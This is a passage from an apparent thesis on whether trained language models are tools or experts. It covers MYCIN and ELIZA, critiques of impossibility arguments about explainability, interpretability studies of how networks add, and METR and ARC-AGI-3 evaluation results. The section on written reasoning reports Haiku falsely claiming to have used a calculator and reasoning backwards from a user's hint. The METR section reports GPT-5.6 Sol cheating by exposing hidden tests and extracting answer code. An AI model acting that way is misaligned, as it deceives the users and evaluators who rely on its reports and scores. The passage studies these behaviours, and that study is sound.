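MYCIN scored highest, but by only two ratings over the best specialist and on only ten cases. Yu and colleagues' statistical test shows that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, which is to be expected when one was a student. It doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, and it seems fairer to say that it was about as good. The judges also disagreed with one another. In one case, four prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin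 alone as unacceptable.

A person had to read each case summary and type answers to MYCIN's questions, usually 50 or 60 of them. The evaluation therefore shows that a readable program can match specialists once someone has turned the case into answers to set questions. This is significant for the thesis because it means a program can perform at expert level without being opaque, at least on structured input.

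### What the rules left out

MYCIN never went into routine use, and the team never carried out its planned trial on hospital wards. This was partly because few doctors wanted to type so many answers and hospitals didn't have computers that could run the program, but the rules also caused some of the trouble.

John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth project, told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid, the fluid around a baby in the womb, had come from a male patient, and the program accepted this. Its builders had written a rule that male patients are not pregnant, to avoid pointless lines of questioning, but they had not written one that men have no amniotic fluid. People often call this sort of failure brittleness, because the program performs well on the cases its builders had in mind and absurdly on others, without warning.

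*Major Lessons from This Work* recommends MYCIN's method for problems in a "closed world", where a fairly small vocabulary covers everything that might come up. MYCIN had a list of 120 organisms and assessed each patient's condition at a single moment. Answering taxpayers' letters is not a closed-world problem, because a small vocabulary can't cover everything the letters might raise.

Getting MYCIN's rules out of the doctors was also slow. At each meeting the doctors stated some rules, and Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, showed them what the program did with them. Experts found it much easier to criticise a rule when looking at a particular case than in the abstract. The team also noticed that the more complex the subject was, the less time experts seemed able to spare for it. When experts used different concepts, the team had no tool for reconciling them, and the best solution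 it found was to put one person in charge. Six doctoral dissertations came out of MYCIN and related programs, and other people contributed at least as much work. MYCIN ended up with about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts, which covered only a few kinds of infection.

Even the finished rules could be hard to understand. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls an essay he wrote in 1975 about why one simple rule, against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, was so puzzling. Anyone can predict from the rule what MYCIN will do for a four-year-old, but the rule doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. Without knowing the reason, a reader can't judge whether to make an exception for a child who might otherwise die. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey argued that rules like MYCIN's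 condense a model of a disease into a link between evidence and conclusion, and that only the model can justify the link.

The MYCIN team declined to publish the rules for doctors and students to learn from, saying they were "not readable as text". So a person may be able to predict every output of a rule-based program and still not know why the outputs are right. The thesis contrasts systems that people can explain with systems they can't, and MYCIN doesn't fit neatly into the first group.

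### A program that accepted any sentence

The MYCIN team experimented with letting doctors describe a patient in ordinary prose. The facts the program picked out were largely correct, but it missed many. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s, accepted any sentence and had far simpler rules than MYCIN. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the sentence for keywords, split the sentence around the most important one and fitted the pieces into a stock reply, changing "my" to "your". If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on".

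Suppose the taxpayer with the café job had typed "My father died in the spring". ELIZA had a rule for "my" followed by a word for a relative, and one of its replies was "Tell me more about your family". She might have found this considerate, but she could have got the same reply by typing "My father sold boilers", because the rule applied whatever she said about him.

Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without appearing stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in saying it. ELIZA's users likewise assumed a purpose, though the program had none. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, and after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

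Accepting unstructured input is not much of an achievement by itself. ELIZA could take any sentence because it imitated a therapist, and almost no reply in that setting counts as wrong. A program that advises a taxpayer can be wrong in many ways, and it is of no use to her if it asks about her family but never asks when she let her property.

### Knowledge that experts cannot state

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a reason why interviews with experts might never yield enough rules. In 1966 he wrote that "we know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually can't say how. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. He also gave the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by steering along a series of curves. For a given tilt, the sharpness of each curve is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this,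 and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner from falling off. A rule can therefore describe what someone does even though she can't state it or use it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, both at Berkeley, argued that experts don't follow rules at all. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) summarise the five-stage model of skill they published in 1986: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice at chess applies rules about features she can recognise without understanding the position, such as which side has more pieces. With experience she starts to notice things that depend on context, such as a weakness on the king's side. A proficient player sees after a few seconds that the issue is whether to attack on that side. For an expert, the right move "just pops into his head".

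Dreyfus and Dreyfus support this with several observations. Experts act much faster and more easily than people working through a problem, and they are rarely aware of applying a theory. If they go back to the rules they once learned, they become halting and clumsy. Expert systems had not matched true experts in fields where people could check the quality of the results. Artificial neural networks had begun to do moderately intelligent things, although nobody could interpret their computations as applying a theory.

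The rival view is that experts still follow rules, but unconsciously. Dreyfus and Dreyfus call this exceedingly implausible, "although it is not provably mistaken", but their evidence against it is weaker than they suggest. People produce grammatical sentences at several words a second and mostly can't state the grammar, yet many linguists think they follow unconscious rules. We would also expect an expert who followed unconscious rules to have little to say about them in an interview.

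The argument from the failures of expert systems did not hold up in chess. Five years after it was made, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with rules that people had written. The win shows that a program can reach an expert's level at a task without doing it the way the expert does, though we can learn little from it about how Kasparov chose his moves.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus were more far-sighted about neural networks. They warned that networks trained on the same cases could agree on all of them and differ completely on new ones, a problem that D'Amour and colleagues measured in 2020. They thought a network would first have to acquire something like a beginner's concepts, as a human learner does. Nobody built such a stage into language models, though the models train on many textbooks.

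### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Quan Cheng, a researcher at Tsinghua University, draws a much stronger conclusion from this history. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, offers a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that completely describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.
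3. Such a set of rules is functionally equivalent to an expert system.
4. History and practice show that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of language models lie in the part that readable rules can't fully capture. If this were right, it would strongly support the thesis about tools and experts, because nobody could read the part of a language model that makes it good at its work.

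This argument uses "expert system" in two senses. A complete set of readable rules counts as an expert system only if the term covers any program that runs on readable rules. But the historical evidence of weakness concerns particular systems, mostly built in the 1980s from interviews with specialists. If somebody had rules that described a language model's behaviour on every input, a machine that applied them would be an expert system as good as the model, because it would behave the same way. We can't tell from the record of the 1980s whether such a system is possible.

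In the 1950s a good club player could beat any chess program, but that didn't show that written rules could never produce master-level chess. The programs were weak because of the particular rules and machines people had at the time. Expert systems were also limited to what specialists managed to put into words. Researchers who try to work out rules from a trained network's weights don't depend on what specialists can say, whether or not they succeed.

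The claim that expert systems are "strictly weaker" also needs more support than Cheng gives it. It implies that language models can do everything expert systems can and more. Cheng cites a 1998 textbook on expert systems, but it appeared about twenty years before the first large language models, so it can't compare the two. The claim seems plainly true for writing letters and holding conversations, but it is less clear for narrow tasks where people want the same answer every time and a rule they can check.

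Even if some part of what a language model does can't be put into readable rules, that part isn't necessarily the valuable one. A model that correctly works out a tax bill is doing something useful that a few short rules describe completely. And some behaviour that nobody can explain has no value, such as the mistakes that one copy of an image network makes and another avoids only because their random seeds differ.

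Cheng also considers whether a language model could explain itself, and rejects the idea, citing Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which Cheng takes to show that a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself from within. The theorem is about what axioms can prove, not whether a system can describe itself. In its usual modern form, it applies to any consistent set of axioms that a machine could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Any such set leaves some statements about whole numbers neither proved nor refuted.

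Gödel's theorem is not a reason to distrust a language model's account of how it reached an answer, though there may be good reasons to distrust it. A model that answers a letter is not deriving theorems from axioms, so it is hard to see how Gödel's theorem applies. His proof also depends on the system being able to describe its own formulas and proofs, which he coded as numbers. Programmers can likewise write short programs that print their own complete text.

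Cheng similarly objects that if a larger system is used to explain a smaller one, someone would then have to explain the larger system, and so on forever. But a doctor can explain to a patient how a kidney works even though nobody has explained how the doctor's brain works.

Cheng argues that tacit knowledge can't be put into words because words and rules are discrete, and no number of them can capture variables that depend on one another continuously. In an old Chinese story, for example, Cook Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment before. Cheng disagrees with the sociologist Harry Collins, who holds that the physics of cycling can be fully explained in principle, but that people can't calculate fast enough to use it.

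Collins seems to have the stronger argument. Mathematicians routinely write down continuous relations in discrete symbols. In a simple epidemic model, two short equations describe how the numbers of infected and susceptible people change continuously and affect each other. A language model running on a computer isn't even strictly continuous, because a weight stored in two bytes can have at most 65,536 different values. People can't read the weights because there are so many of them and they depend on one another. This is much closer to the quantitative difficulty that Cheng dismisses than to a barrier of principle.

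After years of interviews, specialists had stated rules good enough for a program to choose treatment for meningitis once someone had typed in the facts, but nobody managed to get rules from them that would let a program answer letters.

### What the Complexity Gap theorem proves

Cheng cites a mathematical result by Shrisha Rao and says the argument from expert systems reaches a stronger conclusion. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats a model f and an explanation g as functions that each give an output for every input. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem is that if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the kind of computer, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

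If g gave the same output as f for every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no greater than K(g). But K(g) is smaller than K(f) by the theorem's assumption, so the two functions must differ on at least one input.

This is correct, but it follows almost immediately from the definition, and a difference on one input may not matter to anybody. Suppose a damaged file makes the revenue office's calculator add a random surcharge at 1,000 different incomes. Any program that fully reproduces this behaviour has to contain the 1,000 surcharges, so it will be fairly long. The few lines of tax law are much shorter, and they still explain every correct bill. Here the simple explanation leaves out only the worthless part of the behaviour, which is the reverse of what Cheng claims about language models.

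Program length is also a poor measure of readability. Rao counts a function as interpretable if its shortest program is no longer than a chosen threshold. The hash function SHA-256 would pass a threshold of a few pages, though nobody can see why a particular input produces a particular output. A telephone directory would fail because no short program generates all its numbers, even though anyone can use it. There is also no general way to compute K(f), the length of the shortest program, so nobody knows how short an explanation of a given language model would have to be for the theorem to rule out a perfect match.

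Rao has a more ambitious theorem about random functions, in which a coin toss decides the yes-or-no answer for each input. Rao claims that an explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right as stated. For a large table, an explanation that copied out three quarters of the answers and gave "no" for the rest would be well within Rao's limit on length. It would be wrong for only about an eighth of the inputs, since "no" would be right for about half of the rest. Rao's calculation does work for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the length of the table. Even so, the theorem is about random functions, and a model that answers letters sensibly does not choose its answers at random.

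Neither of these theorems takes account of how well the model performs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove an inequality that does. They use perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts the right outputs. Leaving out some small terms, the inequality is:

expected log perplexity + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ expected complexity of the right output, given the input

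If the correct outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, a full explanation of the model has to be long, and people can only read and remember so much. Suzuki and Wang conclude that in most applications people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for their purpose. This advice assumes that people can explain those parts, and it would fail if Cheng were right that the valuable parts are exactly the ones people can't explain.

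The inequality may also be a weaker constraint than it seems. The shortest description of a reply is never much longer than the reply itself, because one can always write the reply out. So if the right replies are about two pages long, the right-hand side is at most about two pages, and the inequality can't rule out a completely faithful explanation of that length. Hardly anyone expects to find a two-page account of everything a language model does, but that doubt comes from looking at the weights, not from the theorem.

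## Whether a readable account can be recovered from a trained model

The theorems don't rule out a readable account of a working language model, so people have to find out by experiment whether they can get one. *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart, 2026) examines what scientists mean when they call machine learning opaque, such as that they have difficulty predicting what a model will do. Part of the problem is that nobody can inspect all the steps of the computation, which is the kind of opacity Humphreys described. Another part is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models. "It charges 20 per cent above the allowance" is a higher-level description of the tax calculator, and it's far more useful than a list of which transistors switch on. The number of steps in a given computation won't change, but researchers may still find the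 higher-level descriptions they lack today.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover readable accounts of how trained networks work. They record a network's activations, which are the numbers its units output as it processes an input. They then look for features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for something a person can name, such as "this text is inside quotation marks". Next, they trace the circuits through which some features strengthen or weaken others and so affect the output. Because a pattern could be a coincidence, they also switch a feature off or swap it for another, and check whether the output changes as their account predicts.

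Language models are hard to interpret partly because most of their units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect units do this partly because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them.

### How a small network adds

The best-understood case is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, that adds two numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, as hours do on a clock, so 70 + 60 gives 17 instead of 130. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how the network does the addition.

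There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them. It soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest, which suggests it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, it fairly suddenly began to answer the others correctly too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

The trained network adds by rotating around a circle. For 70 + 60, it does roughly the following:

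1. It turns each number into an angle by giving every unit 14/113 of a full turn. For 70 this comes to 980/113 turns, which is eight full turns and 76/113 of another, or about 242 degrees. For 60 it leaves 49/113 of a turn, or about 156 degrees. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle.
2. It adds the angles. For any angles x and y, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The middle layers compute these combinations approximately. The result is 125/113 of a turn, which is the same point as 12/113, at about 38 degrees. Full turns make no difference on a circle, so the network never has to subtract 113.
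3. It compares this point with every possible answer. The score for an answer c is the cosine of the difference between the two angles, which is 1 if they coincide and lower otherwise. The angle for 17 is also 12/113 of a turn, so 17 scores 1.
4. It repeats all this with 35, 41, 42 and 52 in place of 14, and adds up the scores.

The repetition matters because a single set of angles can give a wrong answer almost the same score as the right one. With 14, the wrong answer 9 is 1/113 of a turn from the right answer, 17, and scores 0.998. With the other four numbers, 9 scores about −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five counted equally, 17 would total 5 points and 9 would total about 1.4.

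### How the researchers checked it

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. They then examined the weights that turn the last hidden units into scores for the 113 answers. Sines and cosines at the five frequencies reproduced these weights with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of the weights' overall size. Of the network's 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

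The interventions are better evidence. When the researchers replaced those 433 units with their formulas, the network's accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores greatly increased the error, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent. When the researchers deleted the sines and cosines of all five frequencies from the last layer's input, the error rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving every answer the same probability.

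The rotation method accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. The other 5 per cent doesn't seem to contribute to the network's success, because it does slightly better when researchers replace its scores with those the method predicts. Cheng compares describing a trained model in words to copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles, and says that however small the tiles get, we can never be certain that what they leave out is inessential. But for this network, researchers could remove what their description left out and measure the effect.

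Looking inside also showed that a network can change how it gets its answers while its scores hardly change. The rotation circuit was forming between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, although performance on both the training questions and the others barely moved. The sudden improvement came later, when a training pressure towards small weights removed the memorised answers.

Modular addition is a favourable case, though, because it has neat mathematical structure and anyone can list all the questions with their correct answers. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis is harder for other modular operations, since some have no known analytical method to look for. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says that a full theoretical understanding of how transformers do even modular addition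 is still challenging. The 2023 analysis also took a great deal of work by hand, for a network that can only do modular addition.

### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried something similar on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model. Its 30 million features often correspond to recognisable concepts, but it doesn't match the original exactly, so they added error terms to cover the difference. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features affected which others, cut it down to the most important parts and grouped similar features under labels. They then tested the graph's predictions by intervening in the original model.

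For example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer. The researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

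Haiku adds quite differently from the small network. To add 36 and 59, it follows two main paths at once. One path estimates the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

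The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that doesn't explicitly ask for a sum. It was active when the model was about to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. They could not explain how the model recognises that a text calls for addition.

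The researchers also gave Haiku a short medical case. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in her upper right abdomen, and the doctor can ask about only one more symptom. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Inside it, the researchers found active features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When they suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. In another case, about a breathless man with swollen ankles, they couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was comparing the two most likely diagnoses.

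Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement, not a measured share of the model's behaviour, and the cases they published are the successes. Even in those, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and they suspect that a faithful description of the model would require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

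The interventions show that the identified steps matter, but not that they are enough on their own. Nanda and colleagues could remove everything their account left out and still have a working network. Nobody has managed this for a commercial language model, so the graphs are best seen as partial explanations of particular replies.

### Models trained to be easier to read

Engineers can also make a network more readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had just a few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept over many units.

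The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do it with an error below a set target while every other unit was frozen at its average value. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall error. The circuits were necessary for the tasks, because performance collapsed when the researchers deleted them and left the rest of the model intact.

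The clearest circuit closes quoted text. Python allows single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. One unit in the model detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. The circuit has nine connections, but its components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit explains one thing they do and not necessarily everything.

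A readable description of a circuit can help people predict a model's mistakes. One such circuit closes lists. To decide whether a list is inside another list, and so needs two closing brackets, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. In a very long list the average gets diluted, so we would expect the model to supply only one bracket where two are needed. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

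Gao and colleagues analysed three circuits by hand and spent roughly a day on each. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading systems. In preliminary experiments, they linked a sparse model to an ordinary one and used it to change the ordinary model's behaviour in predictable ways. They also allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

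*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually. The same is not true of ordinary models. So a single weight in a typical language model means nothing to a reader partly because of how engineers trained the model. Explaining many weights one at a time does not yet explain the whole model, because the same weight can take part in several circuits and do something different in each.

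These experiments pose a difficulty for the thesis about tools and experts. A sparse model can have the same overall error as an ordinary one on the same kind of text, but people can read much more of the sparse model. If readability made something a tool, the sparse model would be closer to a tool even though both models did the job equally well.

### The words a model is disposed to produce

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding what a model is ready to put into words, rather than tracing every step of its computation.

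At a given layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations would alter the model's chances of producing each word in its vocabulary, either next or later in the text. They average the result over a thousand prompts so that it reflects a general disposition rather than the quirks of one prompt. They can then use this average to turn the layer's activations into a ranked list of words. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

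The researchers also suppressed the representations that the lens picks out. The model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. So the lists reveal something the model uses. But Anthropic reports that these representations play no part in most of what a language model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. The lens can only find concepts that are single items in the model's vocabulary, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers call it approximate and incomplete.

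If an official used the lens while a model was reading about the boiler, she might see "repair" and "rent". She would learn something about what the model was taking into account, but not how it got from there to its advice.

### Why a smaller model may be no clearer

The weights of a large model would fill many thousands of books, but there is less to understand than that length suggests. For example, the modular addition network has about 226,000 weights, but its method can be described on one page.

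Larger models also contain a good deal of redundancy. In distillation, engineers train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. In 2019 researchers at the company Hugging Face used this method to make DistilBERT, which has 40 per cent fewer weights than the language model BERT but scored about 97 per cent as high on a standard set of language tests. Engineers can also compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, often with little loss in performance.

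*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that restricting each weight in a network to two or three possible values did not make the network easier to interpret. When trained on modular addition, these networks learned much the same method of sines and cosines as ordinary networks. They seemed slightly harder to interpret because of added noise.

The drone engineers' collision-avoidance networks were likewise much smaller than the table they replaced, but harder to read. Nanda and colleagues made progress because they found the right terms for describing what their network was doing, namely angles and frequencies. Nobody knows whether comparably simple terms exist for describing a model that answers letters.

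### Why the model's own explanation isn't enough

Examining a language model's insides can reveal a different method from the one it describes when asked how it reached an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is how schools teach addition. The graph for the same exchange showed the rough estimate and the memorised last digits instead.

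According to the researchers, the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do addition as training adjusts its weights. These are separate processes, so the model's explanations need not describe how it adds. MYCIN's explanations did match its reasoning, because when a doctor typed HOW, it looked up the rules it had applied.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning deserves somewhat more trust than an explanation given afterwards, because the written steps become part of the model's input and can affect what comes next. Lindsey and colleagues found one case in which Haiku's written reasoning matched its computation. Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working from the square root of 64.

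Haiku did worse with the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. In one reply it claimed to have used a calculator, though it didn't have one, and the researchers found no trace of a real calculation. In another, it had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. The model worked backwards from the hint and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the hint, the model changed its written reasoning to reach the new answer.

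These are a few artificial examples from a small, two-year-old model. They show that written reasoning can give a wrong account of a computation, but not how often this happens.

The written reasoning may still be useful to the official who deals with the taxpayer's letter. If the model cites a rule about repairs, she can check whether that rule covers the boiler. The argument can be sound even if the model reached its conclusion another way, just as a lawyer may find the right precedent only after deciding what she thinks. But a sound argument for one reply doesn't let anyone predict the next one, so it isn't a readable description of the model.

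### If a complete account arrived tomorrow

Suppose someone publishes a 300-page account of a model that answers taxpayers' letters as well as the best human advisers. An official who studies the account for a month can predict what the model will say about a new letter and explain why the advice is right. Engineers delete everything the account leaves out from a copy of the model, and the copy's replies are just as good. The original model, with its weights unchanged, gives the same replies as it did the day before.

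Cheng would say that a readable account can't be recovered from a trained model. The record of expert systems doesn't show that this is impossible, but interpretability research hasn't shown that it can be done for a model of this kind. The example is useful either way because it distinguishes what a system can do from what people know about it.

If having a readable account of a model makes it a mere tool, then whether it is a tool or an expert depends on who knows the account. An official who has read the 300 pages would be using a tool, while a colleague who hasn't read them would be consulting an expert through the same program. The model would become an expert again if every copy of the account were destroyed and everyone forgot it. By the same reasoning, an old payroll system would have become more of an expert as the programmers who understood it retired.

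By the same reasoning, a tax adviser would lose her expertise if neuroscientists described her brain well enough to predict and explain her advice, even if she never got a case wrong. A defender of the thesis could limit it to machines, but would then need a reason other than readability for treating the adviser differently.

It seems more natural to say that recovering a readable account of a trained model doesn't change whether the model is an expert or only a tool. If so, unreadability didn't make it an expert. MYCIN supports this, since people could inspect its rules and it still did about as well as specialists.

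The contents of the account could still change people's minds. It might show that the model finds the most similar letter in a huge stored collection and adapts the reply, or that it works out the facts and applies the law to them. Which method it uses could matter a good deal to whether it understands the letters. But people would be changing their minds because of how the model works, and it already worked that way before anyone published the account.

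The official would be better off with the account, because she could look for letters that the model will get wrong before any taxpayer sends one, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. That could be a reason to use the word "tool" only for systems whose users have this kind of knowledge. Today's language models would then not be tools, but neither would a hand-written program that its owners no longer understand, and nobody would call that program an expert for that reason.

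## How trained systems perform on open-ended professional work

The thesis about tools and experts depends on trained models doing messy work well often enough that their success needs explaining. Researchers test this by giving models work and grading the results, because nobody can check it by reading a model. The scores have risen quickly, but they vary greatly with the kind of work, who grades it and the software around the model.

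### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and records how long the successful attempts take. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. The horizon measures how long a person takes, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

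METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours and an 80 per cent horizon of two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reports a similar ratio. When the tasks get five times shorter, the odds of success rise from even to 4 to 1. On the type of curve METR uses, another fivefold cut, to 24 minutes, raises the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. For 99 per cent success, the tasks would have to take a person less than three minutes, so a ten-hour horizon is far from dependable ten-hour work. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them properly.

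A task's length is also a poor predictor of whether a particular model will complete it. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third and gets mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks a model can't do in order to find its limit. METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current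 tasks. The Mythos figure is therefore a lower bound and can't be used to work out how much better Mythos is than Opus.

Even below 16 hours, multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

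METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, unlike a letter about a café and a boiler. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from such unrealistic tasks about whether models could replace workers. That seems too strong, since software engineers have to write programs that pass tests. But METR itself reports that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a related criticism using OpenAI's published figures on its own research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's models could finish 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

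### Which successes should count?

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different time horizons from the same set of attempts. The model had often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task ruled out. In one task it hid code in a trial submission that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

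| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The middle interval is so wide, reaching more than five years of full-time work, because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

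Counting the cheating as failure seems right for measuring how often the model does the work as asked. But this could underestimate what the model can do, because it might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting the cheating as success measures how well the model can get a passing mark, which is a real ability but not one a client wants to pay for.

Smith's programmer had a similar problem when her program returned 1 and 14, which met the specification but weren't what she wanted. METR's scoring programs are specifications too, and people had to inspect GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to decide which passes were genuine. So even for software, where a machine can check the answer, a person may still have to judge whether the model succeeded.

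### One model with two scores

The score can also change greatly when the model stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says people can solve all the games. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the foundation published two scores for it, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

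ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the difference comes from the harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation the model uses before it acts.

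| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
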